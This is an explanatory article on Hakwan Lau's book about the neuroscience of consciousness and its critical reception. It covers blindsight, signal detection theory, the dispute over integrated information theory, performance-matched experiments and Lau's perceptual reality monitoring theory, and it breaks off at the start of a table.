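# Hakwan Lau's "In Consciousness We Trust": its arguments and their reception

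## The book and the two kinds of theory it opposes

Oxford University Press published the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's *In Consciousness We Trust: The Cognitive Neuroscience of Subjective Experience* in February 2022. The book is about what it is like for someone to see, hear or feel something, which philosophers also call phenomenal consciousness. Much of what a brain does, such as widening the pupils in the dark, involves no such experience, and Lau asks what is different about the processes that do. His answer is perceptual reality monitoring, in which a mechanism at the front of the brain automatically classifies activity in the sensory areas as either reflecting the world or being only noise.

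The book runs to 240 pages, is free to read online and draws on about twenty years of Lau's research. Ian Phillips and Simon Brown (2022), in their review *Hakwan Lau's In Consciousness We Trust*, describe it as both memoir and manifesto. It also surveys the field, which makes it an unusual mixture for an academic monograph. Lau pays tribute to his mentors and students, and admits that some of his earlier studies were flawed and that some findings failed to replicate. In roughly the first half of the nine chapters, he reviews the evidence and criticizes the two kinds of theory that he thinks dominate the field. He presents his own theory in the sixth chapter, "A Centrist Manifesto". Oxford University Press lists the last three as "Are we Alone?", "Making Ourselves Useful" and "What of the Hard Problem", the hard problem being why any physical process should come with experience.

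Lau grew up in Hong Kong, studied philosophy and cognitive science there, and earned his doctorate at Oxford under the neuroscientist Richard Passingham. He worked at Columbia University and the University of California, Los Angeles, then from 2021 at the RIKEN Center for Brain Science in Japan. According to his CV, he moved to Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea in September 2024. He now co-directs a brain imaging centre there, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site.

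### Measuring what people see

The book is part of a long search for the neural correlates of consciousness, the brain activity that makes a perception conscious rather than unconscious. Researchers usually show people the same faint shape many times, sort the trials by whether the person reports seeing it, and look for differences in brain activity between the two sets. Lau thinks most such comparisons are confounded, mainly because people also do the task better when they see the shape.

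Blindsight is the field's most famous case. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex, the first area of the brain's outer layer to receive signals from the eyes, can respond correctly to things they say they do not see. Deciding whether to believe them is harder than it looks, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose an observer has to say on each trial whether a faint flash appeared. A "yes" when there was a flash is a hit, and a "yes" when there was none is a false alarm. Signal detection theory, the standard way of analysing such answers, separates two things that the raw answers mix together. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the observer tells flash from no flash. The criterion, c, is how strong the evidence must be before the observer says "yes". In the simplest version of the theory,

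d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Take an observer with 84% hits and 16% false alarms. The two z values are about +1 and −1, so d′ is 2 and c is 0. A more cautious observer has 50% hits and about 2% false alarms. Now the z values are 0 and −2, so d′ is again 2, but c is 1. The second observer denies seeing half of the flashes, while telling flash from no flash exactly as well as the first. So when someone says "I saw nothing", there may have been no experience, or there may have been a weak one and a cautious speaker.

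Researchers often also measure metacognition, the monitoring of one's own mental states. After each answer, they ask participants to rate their confidence or place a bet, then check whether confidence is higher when the answer is right. Metacognition particularly interests Lau because he favours a higher-order theory, on which a mental state is conscious only if the mind also represents itself as being in that state. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, calls him perhaps the leading scientific defender of that approach. Critics have long objected that higher-order theories require too much thinking for an experience as simple as seeing a tomato. In Lau's version, the higher-order part happens automatically, without reflection.

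### The case against global theories

Lau divides mainstream theories into two camps. Global theorists such as Bernard Baars and Stanislas Dehaene think information is conscious when it becomes available to many mental systems at once, including attention, memory, planning and report. Most of them think a "workspace" of long-range neurons broadcasts this information, mainly in the parietal cortex and the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain's outer layer. Local theorists such as Victor Lamme and Ned Block think certain activity within the sensory areas is enough for conscious perception, whether or not the rest of the mind can use it.

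Not everyone would divide the field as Lau does. Mudrik and colleagues (2025) describe a 2022 debate to which the field's main scientific society invited defenders of four theories: Dehaene's workspace theory, Lamme's theory, higher-order theory and integrated information theory. Lau treats the first two as opposite extremes and places his own higher-order view between them, while the fourth falls outside that range.

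Lau's first objection to the global camp is that it predicts too much frontal activity. If seeing something means broadcasting it across the brain, the frontal areas should be very active whenever anyone sees anything. Lau thinks frontal activity is critical for experience but modest (p. 129), well short of what a broadcast would need. Some dispute even that it is critical. Morales and Lau (2020), in *The Neural Correlates of Consciousness*, acknowledge that neuroscientists still do not entirely agree on which neural features conscious perception requires.

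Most of his other objections make the opposite point, that too many of the processes global theorists thought needed a conscious broadcast can occur without awareness. A 2007 experiment by Lau and Passingham suggested that a cue people did not report seeing could activate a "task set", the mental processes a person readies for a particular task. Simon van Gaal and colleagues reported in 2010 that unseen signals to withhold a response engaged the prefrontal network that inhibits actions. Darinka Trübutschek and colleagues argued in 2017 that working memory, the short-term holding of information for use, can operate without consciousness.

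Lau concedes that such studies do not prove awareness was wholly absent. Some rely on asking people whether they saw anything, and a cautious observer, as described above, may deny seeing something faint. Others tested too few people or trials to rule out weak awareness. He gives more weight to two studies of GY, a blindsight patient. In the first, Navindra Persaud and Alan Cowey told GY to name an interval in which a stimulus had *not* appeared in his blind field. In some conditions, he chose the interval with the stimulus more often than chance would predict. Someone aware of the stimulus should have been able to follow the instruction. In the second study, GY bet on his answers, and his bets matched his accuracy less closely for the blind field than for normal vision.

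Phillips and Brown do not see why these two results escape the worries that Lau raises about the others. Phillips is a party to this dispute. He argued in 2021 that blindsight is degraded conscious vision, and Lau and Matthias Michel published a rebuttal. The point about the bets is still fair. GY's betting is evidence that he has trouble telling when he is right, but very faint vision could cause the same trouble.

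Defenders of a global theory can also reply to the other experiments. Their theory concerns information that reaches many systems at once, and a hidden cue that affects one control process has not done that. The experiments therefore count most against versions of the theory in which task control or working memory always requires consciousness. Lau's further example, aphantasia, is also inconclusive. People with aphantasia report having no mental images, yet many do well on visual memory tasks. They may be using unconscious images, which would support Lau's argument, or they may be consciously remembering positions and descriptions instead.

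The most unusual evidence comes from decoded neurofeedback, a technique that Lau and his collaborators helped pioneer. Researchers first use fMRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, to find the pattern of activity that goes with seeing something frightening, such as a snake. Later, a participant lies in the scanner with no snake in view and receives a reward whenever a computer detects the snake pattern in their brain activity. Participants are not thinking about snakes and do not know what the rewarded activity represents, yet their bodily fear response is weaker when they next see a snake.

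If that holds up, a brain signal can produce lasting learning about snakes in people who never had the snake in mind, which is a strong effect for something nobody experienced. Phillips and Brown call the method exciting but still nascent. The HKU Bulletin's *One Consciousness, Undivided* (2018), a University of Hong Kong account of this work, reports a reduction in the physical effects of phobia, which is not the same as feeling less afraid. That difference matters a great deal to patients, but it hardly affects the argument against global theories, since a bodily change is still an effect.

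Lau also objects, on more philosophical grounds, that global theorists cannot explain why experience seems so rich and would have to count some very simple robots as conscious.

### The case against local theories

Lau argues against the local camp that sensory activity and experience do not always change together. His main example is binocular rivalry. An experimenter shows a different picture to each eye, and the viewer sees one picture for a few seconds and then the other, rather than a blend. According to Lau, early sensory activity stays equally strong for both pictures throughout (pp. 41–44). If so, that activity cannot determine which picture the viewer experiences, and the neural correlate of the switch must lie later in processing, in prefrontal areas.

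His second example is the stability of ordinary vision. Shifts of attention constantly raise and lower activity in the sensory areas, but the room does not seem to brighten and fade (pp. 88–89). A theory that ties experience directly to sensory activity has to explain this. Lau also notes that some blindsight patients, who lack the primary visual cortex, still report conscious experiences of motion, so activity there cannot be necessary for all visual experience.

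Phillips and Brown reply that these examples mainly count against simple local theories, on which experience mirrors all activity in the primary visual cortex. Few local theorists hold such a view, and Block does not restrict his to the primary visual cortex. Lamme distinguishes a first sweep of signals travelling forward through the visual areas from recurrent activity, in which later areas send signals back to earlier ones. He considers only the recurrent activity conscious, so equal activity in the forward sweep would not count against his theory. Lau has separate criticisms of Lamme (p. 134), but the mismatch in rivalry is not enough by itself to refute him.

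Lau describes rivalry differently in the blog post *Why I Am Not a Biopsychist* (2020), in a way that could help the local theorist. He imagines a viewer whose eyes are shown different pictures, one of a cat and one of a monkey, and says that while the viewer sees the cat, the neurons that represent the monkey fire relatively little. The two descriptions are compatible if early visual areas respond equally to both pictures and later ones respond more to the picture the viewer sees. But many of those later areas are still sensory. A local theorist could locate experience there, without involving the prefrontal cortex, so the argument from rivalry needs evidence that activity in the later sensory areas also fails to match what people see.

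### The politics of the field and integrated information theory

Lau also criticizes how his colleagues conduct themselves. He complains of an "unduly heavy focus on personal glory and stardom" (p. 8) and of dependence on "a few wealthy private donors" (p. 10), and near the end he calls reform of the field's politics "the Truly Hard Problem of consciousness" (p. 217). His own CV lists three grants from private Templeton foundations, worth about $890,000 together, and larger sums from the US National Institutes of Health. Phillips and Brown doubt that the field's sociology is the underlying cause of its difficulties. They think Lau underrates a more pessimistic view, that the science of consciousness struggles because its basic methodological problems may have no solution.

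The theory Lau most wants out of the mainstream is integrated information theory (IIT), developed by Giulio Tononi of the University of Wisconsin and colleagues. They begin with features they take every experience to have, such as being unified and specific, and then ask what sort of physical system could have them. In their theory, the amount of consciousness in a system corresponds to Φ (phi), a measure of how far the system's parts work as an integrated whole. Because the definition of Φ isn't specific to brains, the theory implies that some things very unlike brains are conscious, including a suitably connected grid of logic gates that is doing nothing. Nobody has computed Φ for a real physical system; researchers compute proxies instead.

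Lau's public opposition began before the book. In 2019 he and 45 other researchers sent an open letter to the US National Institutes of Health about its plans for neuroethics. They accepted that consciousness goes with complex activity in human brains, but wrote that extending this to all physical systems was not established or testable "at the moment". Dehaene, a global theorist, and Block, a local theorist, both signed, as did the neuroscientist Anil Seth.

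The 2023 dispute was much louder. The Cogitate Consortium had tested IIT against Dehaene's workspace theory by scanning the brains of 267 volunteers in eight laboratories. Proponents of both theories had endorsed the design. Zimmer (2025) reports in *The New York Times* that each theory made some correct predictions and some wrong ones. Lau reviewed the consortium's paper negatively for *Nature*, objecting that the consortium had not carefully laid out where in the brain it would test each prediction. He posted his review online in August 2023 and then helped write an open letter that 124 researchers signed.

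The signatories called IIT pseudoscience. Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023) quotes them at length. Their better argument was that the experiments had tested only some peripheral predictions with no logical tie to the theory's core, so it was misleading for the press to call IIT a "leading" theory. They also listed consequences they found absurd, such as conscious organoids (clumps of brain tissue grown in a dish) and perhaps conscious plants, and worried about the effect on coma care and abortion law. In Academica's *Preprint calling theory a pseudoscience creates uproar in research community*, Lau expressed concern that IIT may owe its standing more to the media than to acceptance among academics.

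Many colleagues who had their own doubts about IIT disliked the letter. The philosopher David Chalmers compared it to "dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute", and warned that policymakers would apply the charge to all consciousness research. Erik Hoel, in *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"* (2023), feared a "consciousness winter" in which nobody could study the subject respectably. He also reviewed the press coverage and denied that it had oversold IIT. The PAC Lab at the University of Florida had the opposite worry about reputation. Public agencies were at last showing interest in funding the field, and the lab asked in its statement what one could honestly tell them about IIT's main claims.

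IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and colleagues (2025) followed their letter with a more careful case in March 2025. *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* argues that IIT's core claims are untestable even in principle. This is a stronger objection than the list of absurdities, because a theory can have bizarre consequences and still be testable. *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, 2025) replies that IIT explains consciousness in objective, testable terms. It sees the attack as a sign of a crisis among those who think of consciousness as a kind of computation, a group that includes Lau. Seth had signed the milder letter of 2019 but did not join the harsher campaign. *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* (Gomez-Marin and Seth, 2025) critically examines the charge of pseudoscience and considers what the field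 could learn from the dispute.

When the Cogitate paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2025, Lau told Zimmer that he did not have the impression it had done anything to the theories. Readers may want to keep in mind that Lau has a rival theory, but that does not affect whether anyone could test IIT's core claims.

### How readers received the book

The warm praise on the book's jacket comes from friends. Chris Frith calls the book essential, and Ned Block and Joseph LeDoux also endorsed it. All three had signed the 2019 letter with Lau, and Block and LeDoux have shared grants with him. Seth (2022) highly recommended the book on Twitter, describing Lau as a colleague and friend. In *Excerpt from BS 196 with Hakwan Lau*, the closing remarks of a podcast interview, Campbell recommends the book to students and researchers but wants the body and the emotions to have a place in the story.

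In their review, Phillips and Brown disagree with Lau about a good deal but still call the book a must-read for anyone interested in the science of consciousness. They regard it as a roadmap with a promising sketch of a theory, though they find the sketch incomplete in places. Lau says little about the computations his mechanism performs or the neurons that perform them, and most of what he offers concerns vision.

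Phillips and Brown also object to Lau's division of theories into two camps. A 2022 survey by Seth and Tim Bayne listed 22 theories of consciousness, and many of them fit neither camp. Phillips and Brown are bothered most by the omission of biological and evolutionary theories from researchers such as Bjorn Merker and Peter Godfrey-Smith. Many of these theorists study circuits below the cortex that combine what an animal senses with what its body needs, such as food or warmth, and they try to trace how simple forms of consciousness first arose. In a 2020 blog post, Lau called the view that consciousness requires living material worth taking seriously, though he did not hold it. His book presents his theory as a middle ground between the two camps, and Phillips and Brown suspect that readers who never accepted that division will find the result "more reactionary than revolutionary".

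## Why experiments on consciousness often measure something else

Most of the evidence that global and local theorists argue over comes from experiments that subtract the average brain activity on trials where people miss a faint stimulus from the average on trials where they see it. The difference should be the activity that makes a perception conscious, but only if the two sets of trials are otherwise the same, and usually they differ in quite a lot of other ways.

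### What else differs between seen and unseen trials

The stimulus often differs between the seen and unseen conditions, because the easiest way to stop people seeing something is to dim it, shorten it or cover it up. In *The Neural Substrates of Conscious Perception without Performance Confounds*, Morales, Odegaard and Maniscalco give the extreme example of comparing a person's brain with their eyes open and closed. The two scans would look very different, but hardly any of the difference would have to do with consciousness. Some researchers avoid the problem by showing the same faint stimulus every time and letting perception vary by itself, but then the brain's state varies too. Attention wanders, and brain activity just before the stimulus appears helps predict whether the person will see it.

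Trials with and without conscious perception can also differ in what participants report. In a 2001 experiment by Dehaene and colleagues, participants named a word whenever they thought one had appeared, and otherwise had nothing to report. Prefrontal activity was the main difference between the two kinds of trial, but it may have come from naming the word. Michel and Morales (2019), in *Minority reports*, accept this criticism of the 2001 experiment but not of most later ones, in which participants had to respond on every trial, whether or not they had seen anything.

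Someone who sees a word has more to notice and remember than someone who sees nothing, which can confound experiments on consciousness. Workspace theorists had long treated a brain wave called the P3b as a sign of consciousness, but Michael Pitts and colleagues found that participants produced it only when what they saw was relevant to their task. In *Conscious Perception and the Prefrontal Cortex*, Michel counts this as a success for experiments that don't ask participants to report what they see. But he doubts that such experiments can remove the other confounds, because people still think about and remember things that nobody asks them about.

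Lau worries most about differences in how well people do the task. Someone who sees a shape can usually also say what it was and where it was, because a stronger signal has reached the rest of the brain. Subtracting brain activity on unseen trials from activity on seen trials may therefore pick out activity that goes with perceiving well, whether or not the perception is conscious. Discarding the wrong answers would bring both sets of trials to 100% correct but would not solve the problem, because some of the correct answers on unseen trials would be lucky guesses with almost no signal behind them.

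### Matching performance

Lau's remedy is to find two conditions in which people do a task equally well but report different experiences. Suppose a person looks for a faint flash under blue light and then under red light, and the flash appears on half of the trials:

| | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) | "Seen" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue light | 84.1% | 15.9% | 1 − (−1) = 2 | 0 | 50% |
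| Red light | 69.1% | 6.7% | 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2 | 0.5 | 38% |

The person can tell flash from no flash equally well under both lights, but says "seen" less often under the red one. An experimenter could therefore subtract one condition from the other without comparing good performance with bad. The match depends on using d′, because the raw scores differ slightly, at 84% and 81% correct. But these results cannot show whether the red light weakened the person's experience or only made them more reluctant to say "seen".

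Lau and Passingham (2006), in *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, briefly showed healthy volunteers a diamond or a square, then a second figure, the mask, that fitted around its outline and made it harder to see. Participants said which shape had appeared, then whether they had seen it or guessed. With this kind of mask, accuracy falls and then rises again as the delay before the mask gets longer, so a short delay and a long one can produce the same accuracy, as delays of 33 and 100 milliseconds did here. At the shorter delay, participants were more likely to say they had guessed, according to Bownds (2006) in *Brain correlates of visual consciousness*.

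In the scanner, only the middle part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper side of the frontal lobe, was more active at the longer delay. Parietal activity did not differ significantly, even when Lau and Passingham relaxed their statistical threshold. When they instead compared correct and incorrect answers, they found differences across much of the frontal, parietal and temporal cortex. That pattern looked like the one earlier researchers had linked to consciousness, and Lau and Passingham suggested that some of the earlier parietal findings had really reflected performance.

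This experiment is the best support for Lau's view that frontal areas make a real but modest contribution to experience. But as Michel points out, fMRI misses small differences, so other areas may have differed too. Participants also reported seeing the shape on some trials at both delays, so the experiment compared more awareness with less. The activity that makes something more vivid need not be the activity that makes it conscious.

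The 2011 study in which GY bet on his answers involved a much larger difference in awareness. Navindra Persaud, Lau and colleagues weakened the stimuli on GY's normal side until he could discriminate them only as well as those on his blind side. Michel and Lau report in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* that he still said he was aware of 43% of the stimuli on the normal side and 3% on the blind side. Frontal and parietal areas were more active for the normal side, which is hard to explain by signal strength because the stimuli there were weaker. But the 2006 experiment found no difference in the parietal cortex, so the two experiments agree only about the frontal areas. The 2011 results also come from one man with an unusual brain.

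### Equal scores, unequal signals

Two conditions can produce the same score from different internal signals. Morales and colleagues, all of whom have published with Lau, explain how with a simple model. Suppose a person has to tell left-tilted stripes from right-tilted ones. Left-tilted stripes produce internal evidence that averages −1, right-tilted stripes produce evidence that averages +1, and both vary with a standard deviation of 1. The person answers "right" whenever the evidence is above 0, and feels confident whenever it is beyond 2 in either direction. If everything except the person's rules is doubled, the averages become −2 and +2 and the standard deviation becomes 2. The averages are still two standard deviations apart, so d′ is 2 in both cases. But the person now feels confident on about 52% of trials, up from 16%, because the evidence is more often extreme.

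Ai Koizumi and colleagues applied this principle to moving dots. When they added dots but kept the proportion that moved together constant, people became more confident without becoming more accurate. Performance matching works, but in this version the more conscious condition has more dots on the screen, so an experimenter who removes the difference in performance has to accept a difference in the stimulus.

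Performance may also match only on the question the experimenter asked. People can tell a square from a diamond equally well in two conditions but be better in one of them at noticing that anything was there. Morales and colleagues call the untested tasks latent tasks, and concede that differences in how well people would do on them could explain differences in brain activity. No single experiment can test every latent task, and something must differ between the conditions for awareness to differ. Morales and colleagues therefore propose combining experiments with different flaws and looking for the brain activity common to all of them.

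The difference in awareness at equal performance seems to depend on how the experimenter measures performance. In Balsdon and Azzopardi's *Absolute and relative blindsight*, a replication of the 2006 masking experiment, the difference disappeared when participants did a forced-choice task designed to remove bias. In such a task, a person picks which of two presentations contained the target, so a general reluctance to say "yes" cannot affect the score. FORRT's atlas of replications lists only a successful one, by Brian Maniscalco and Lau in 2016. It supports the behavioural result, but Lau was also one of the original experimenters.

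### Whether performance is part of consciousness

Other critics deny that performance is a confound. Phillips and Brown draw an analogy with fame. Someone who wants to know which of two people is more famous would not correct for how often strangers recognize them, because being recognized is a large part of being famous. Perhaps being able to tell a square from a diamond is likewise part of consciously seeing either shape.

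Michel and Lau consider the objection that experiments on consciousness should not control for task performance, just as a study of whether height helps in basketball should not control for the length of the players' bones. They reply that performance is not like bone length, because people can sometimes perform a task without being conscious of the stimulus, as in blindsight.

Schwitzgebel, in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, points out that height can also change while bone length stays the same. People are a centimetre or two taller in the morning than at night because the tissue between their bones compresses during the day. But comparing the same people in the morning and at night would be a bad way to study the effects of height, because it would remove nearly all of the variation in height and add a new confound, the time of day. So two things can vary separately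 without one of them being a confound.

Lau's use of performance matching against global theories faces a serious problem. These theories hold that information is conscious when it is available for report, planning and decisions. If so, the ability to discriminate a shape may be part of being conscious of it, and matching performance between conditions would remove some of the difference in consciousness along with the confound. Lau can rule this out only by assuming that the global theory is false, which is what he wants to show. Morales and colleagues describe this difficulty as a kind of circularity.

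The method is still useful because if people perform equally well but reliably report different experiences, that difference needs an explanation whichever theory is right. It is riskier to conclude from matched experiments that consciousness does little. Koizumi's group, for example, made striped patterns that people judged equally accurately but with different confidence, and found that the extra confidence did not help them prepare for a task or hold back a response. But average confidence differed by only 0.2 or 0.3 points on a four-point scale, and a larger difference might have had an effect.

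### Whether blindsight is unconscious

Lau's reply about height and bones relies on blindsight, as does much of his case that the brain can do a lot without awareness. Phillips (2020) attributes the patients' denials of seeing to a cautious criterion. He argues that their experiences are so weak and unusual that the patients hesitate to describe them as seeing.

Michel and Lau answer mainly with the 2011 study. GY was as willing to bet on his answers for the blind side as for the normal side, so he was not simply being timid, but his blind-side bets were a worse guide to which answers were right. He gave both sets of reports in the same experiment, so tiredness or a generally cautious personality can't explain the difference. He had also not learned to tell which trials he got right, despite years of living with blindsight and taking part in similar studies. One might expect him to have learned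 this if he had a faint experience to go on.

Phillips can say that GY used a different criterion on each side because the experiences were so different in kind. Michel and Lau cite experiments in which ordinary observers find it hard to keep separate criteria for different places. But those observers have the same kind of experience in both places and GY, on Phillips's account, does not, which weakens the evidence. Phillips has more trouble explaining why reported awareness also changes within the blind side, for instance when a stimulus moves faster, without a matching change in performance.

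The argument is harder to settle for detection. In signal detection theory, someone's d′ for choosing which of two intervals contained a stimulus should be √2, or about 1.4, times their d′ for saying whether a stimulus is there. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey found that this held for GY's normal side and for moving stimuli on his blind side. With still stimuli on his blind side, he was worse at saying whether one was there than the formula predicts. Phillips attributes this to a criterion that drifted from trial to trial. Michel and Lau ask why it would have drifted only for still stimuli, and suggest that GY was sometimes conscious of motion and could use that experience to keep his criterion steady.

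They also concede that if detection can differ even when discrimination is equal, then matching discrimination alone, as Persaud's group did, is arguably not enough. This weakens the 2011 study, because GY may have discriminated equally well on both sides but detected less on the blind one.

Michel and Lau argue that a strict criterion may operate within perception, before a person decides what to report. Neurons that respond to elephants occasionally fire when there is no elephant, yet people do not have faint elephant experiences all day, so the brain may apply a threshold of its own. If that threshold is too strict in a blindsight patient, the patient has no experience to report. Lau's theory of perceptual reality monitoring includes a mechanism of this sort. But a strict threshold within perception and a strict policy about answering can produce the same hits and false alarms. In *Better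 methods won't achieve consensus*, Phillips argues that improved measures alone cannot end the dispute, because the two sides disagree about how bias and sensitivity relate to consciousness.

Some recent work favours Phillips. In *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand, but require different types of explanations*, Boly (2026) says that people seem to need some awareness of a stimulus to do better than chance. She relies on studies that replace "seen or not seen" with a scale running from no experience, through a brief glimpse, to a clear experience. When people choose "no experience", they perform at chance. She thinks many older results to the contrary came from forcing people to classify a glimpse as "not seen", and from regression to the mean. If researchers select trials or people that scored as unaware on a noisy measure, some will have scored that way by luck, despite a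 little awareness.

*Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* likewise reports that blindsight seems to disappear when patients can use a graded scale. Michel and Lau are not convinced by such reports. They describe a patient who claimed awareness more than half the time but performed at chance on four of five tasks, so the awareness cannot have been of the features the patient was supposed to judge. In people without brain damage, though, even researchers sympathetic to Lau's method have had trouble finding good performance without any awareness. *Normal observers show no evidence for blindsight in facial emotion perception* reports a failed attempt to produce such performance, which was meant to separate awareness from signal processing.

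If Boly is right, the matched experiments are still valid, because they need only a difference in awareness between conditions, and both conditions can include some. Boly's view is a bigger problem for Lau's claims that complex processing can occur with no awareness, since even a weak experience would invalidate the evidence for them.

### Damaging and stimulating the prefrontal cortex

If prefrontal activity helps to make perceptions conscious, damage there should affect what people experience. *Are the Neural Correlates of Consciousness in the Front or in the Back...?* (Boly, Massimini and colleagues, 2017) collects cases in which it apparently did not. Surgeons removed most of both frontal lobes from a man known as Patient A. He later toured a neurological institute in a group that included two neurologists, and nobody noticed anything unusual about him for more than an hour. Another patient,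 KM, lost nearly all of his prefrontal cortex on both sides, and his IQ rose afterwards. Damage further back, however, can take away the experience of colour or the ability to recognize faces. Similarly, electrical stimulation at the back of the brain often makes people see flashes or movement, while stimulation of most of the frontal cortex does not change what they experience.

Michel replies that a patient must be able to monitor or access an experience to report it. If the mechanism that higher-order and workspace theorists propose were destroyed, there would be no report, so any report is evidence that the mechanism survived. This defends the theories better than it defends the claim that the mechanism is in the prefrontal cortex. If someone has lost nearly all of that region and still reports seeing, the natural conclusion is that the mechanism is somewhere else, or at least that it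 can move.

Michel's other replies do bear on location. Few people survive the destruction of the whole prefrontal cortex well enough to take part in experiments, and in those with less damage, other tissue may have taken over. Patients may also fail to notice what they have lost. Among people who lose half of their visual field after brain damage, estimates of how many are unaware of the loss range from 19% to 88%. He therefore wants careful tests instead of casual conversation, and some tests do find deficits. Antoine Del Cul and colleagues found that people with prefrontal damage needed a longer delay between a number and the mask that followed it to see the number, and that the damage affected visibility ratings more than accuracy. Boly's group answers that these patients still saw the numbers, so the prefrontal cortex may adjust experience without producing it.

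Magnetic stimulation allows a cleaner test because researchers can briefly disrupt a healthy brain. Elisabeth Rounis, Lau and colleagues reported in 2010 that disrupting the prefrontal cortex made people less likely to call a target visible but no worse at identifying it, as a higher-order theorist would expect. In 2017 Daniel Bor, Anil Seth and colleagues failed to replicate the result, although Maniscalco and two colleagues disputed their analysis. Other researchers have improved people's detection of very faint stimuli with a magnetic pulse to a frontal area that helps control eye movements. By Lau's own standard, that result is weak evidence about experience because it is a change in performance.

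In 2018, Dinesh Pal and colleagues reversed anaesthesia in rats by delivering a drug to the prefrontal cortex. Delivering it to two parietal sites did not have this effect. The result concerns whether an animal is awake, whereas Lau asks why an animal that is already awake experiences only some of what its brain processes.

### The 2025 test of two theories

The Cogitate Consortium's test of workspace theory and IIT did not match performance. Volunteers saw every picture clearly, for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the researchers varied whether the picture was relevant to the task, which is a good way to separate seeing something from having to respond to it. But the test included no unseen pictures for comparison, so it could not separate the activity that makes someone conscious of a face from the activity that lets them perceive it well.

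Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture disappeared, but the consortium mostly did not find one. IIT theorists had predicted lasting synchrony between visual areas at the back of the brain, which the consortium did not find either. Boly, who supports IIT, argues that the synchrony test was inconclusive because the patients with implanted electrodes had only 12 in early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. She also takes the results as evidence that conscious perception does not require the prefrontal cortex, since activity at the back of the brain tracked the pictures whatever the task. Lau's objection applies to this second argument, because visual areas would be expected to track clearly visible pictures whether or not their activity produced the conscious perception.

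## How perceptual reality monitoring is supposed to work

Activity in the visual areas can closely match a picture without anyone experiencing the picture. Lau's theory starts from the related fact that the same neurons also fire when there is no picture. Michel's *The perceptual reality monitoring theory* gives several examples. Neurons that respond to faces sometimes fire at random, as fast as they would for a real face. If someone memorizes five objects and then spends ten seconds on something else, with nothing to look at, researchers can still tell from activity in the visual areas what the objects were and where they were. When people expect to see something, the neurons that represent it can become active before it appears.

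Imagination raises the same difficulty. In *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) consider why the brain doesn't keep imagination in a separate system, where it couldn't be confused with perception. Someone who wonders whether a couch will fit through a door needs to know how a couch looks as it turns, which the perceptual system has already learned. A separate system would need its own copy of that knowledge. Copying only the image of the couch wouldn't help, because a still image doesn't show how the couch would look from other angles. Reusing the perceptual system is more efficient, but then something has to stop people from mistaking the imagined couch for a real one.

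### From sensory activity to belief

Lau proposes that a mechanism in the prefrontal cortex automatically judges what caused a sensory signal. He calls the part that makes this judgement the discriminator. Some sensory signals never reach it because they are too weak or too brief, and others, such as those in the retina, have no direct route to it. Among the signals that do arrive, the discriminator has to separate those caused by something in the world from random noise and from those the brain produced by imagining, remembering or expecting.

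Michel thinks the most important cue is probably how far the activity rises above the usual noise. Activity of 14 units is a strong cue where noise averages 10, but a weak one where it averages 13. Control over the signal may also help, since images that a person can change at will are more likely to be imaginary, although people also control what they see by moving their eyes. Predictability may be another cue, because signals that arise unintentionally in the brain tend to be less predictable than signals from outside.

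The discriminator then produces a pointer, which in computing is a symbol that gives the location of some information without copying it. If a computer stores today's date at address 100, one program can pass on "100" and another can look up the date there. Suppose activity at address 101 in the visual cortex represents a red dot. The discriminator's output would amount to "101 reflects the world as it is right now" or "101 is internally generated". This output is about one of the brain's own states, which makes the theory a higher-order one, but it doesn't repeat that the dot is red.

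When a belief-forming system receives the pointer and looks up address 101, the person becomes strongly disposed to believe that there is a red dot, even if they know better. Lau calls this tendency "assertoric force". People who know how a magic trick works still see the impossible thing happen and have to hold back the belief that comes with it. Similarly, people in a lucid dream know that they are dreaming, but the dream still feels real.

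On this account, a person consciously perceives the dot if the discriminator sends the belief system a pointer to it, and perceives it unconsciously if not. Phillips and Brown add that in Lau's view the discriminator's output makes it easier to control one's actions and to broadcast the information across the brain, but does not guarantee either. Global theorists identify consciousness with this broadcast, but on Lau's theory the broadcast is only a frequent result of consciousness. The theory also implies that prefrontal activity should show whether someone consciously sees a stimulus, but not necessarily which stimulus. That would fit Lau's view that experience involves modest frontal activity. There is still little evidence that the prefrontal cortex uses anything like pointers, and Michel calls it preliminary.

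The discriminator gets its name from generative adversarial networks, a machine-learning method. One network, the generator, produces artificial examples, such as pictures of faces. Another, the discriminator, receives both real and artificial examples and learns to tell them apart. Each improves in response to the other until the artificial examples look real. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* (Gershman, 2019) proposed that the brain learns in a similar way, and that telling reality from imagination plays an important part in this learning. In Lau's version, the sensory areas correspond to the generator.

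The comparison is imperfect because a computer records which pictures are real during training, while the brain's sensory activity comes with no such labels. Training also makes the generator better at fooling the discriminator, but it would harm a person if their imagination kept getting harder to tell from reality. Phillips and Brown consider the comparison only a broad analogy. They add that Lau leaves unclear whether the discriminator classifies the activity of single neurons, larger groups of neurons or a whole stage of visual processing. Michel's list of cues specifies some of the computation, but he gives no rule for combining cues that conflict.

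### When the expected level of noise is wrong

Michel doubts that the discriminator could track the exact level of noise throughout the sensory areas. He suggests it relies on assumptions, such as an average noise level, which are sometimes wrong. Lau has used this idea since 2008 to explain blindsight.

Suppose that activity in a healthy visual system averages 10 when there is only noise and 14 when there is a stimulus, with a standard deviation of 2 in both cases. The discriminator accepts anything above 12. Damage to the primary visual cortex then lowers the averages to 4 and 6, but the criterion stays at 12. The table also includes a healthy person at a moment when their visual neurons are unusually excitable, which raises both averages by 2:

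| | Noise average | Signal average | Sensitivity (d′) | Picks the right one of two intervals | "Seen" when there is a stimulus | "Seen" when there is none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
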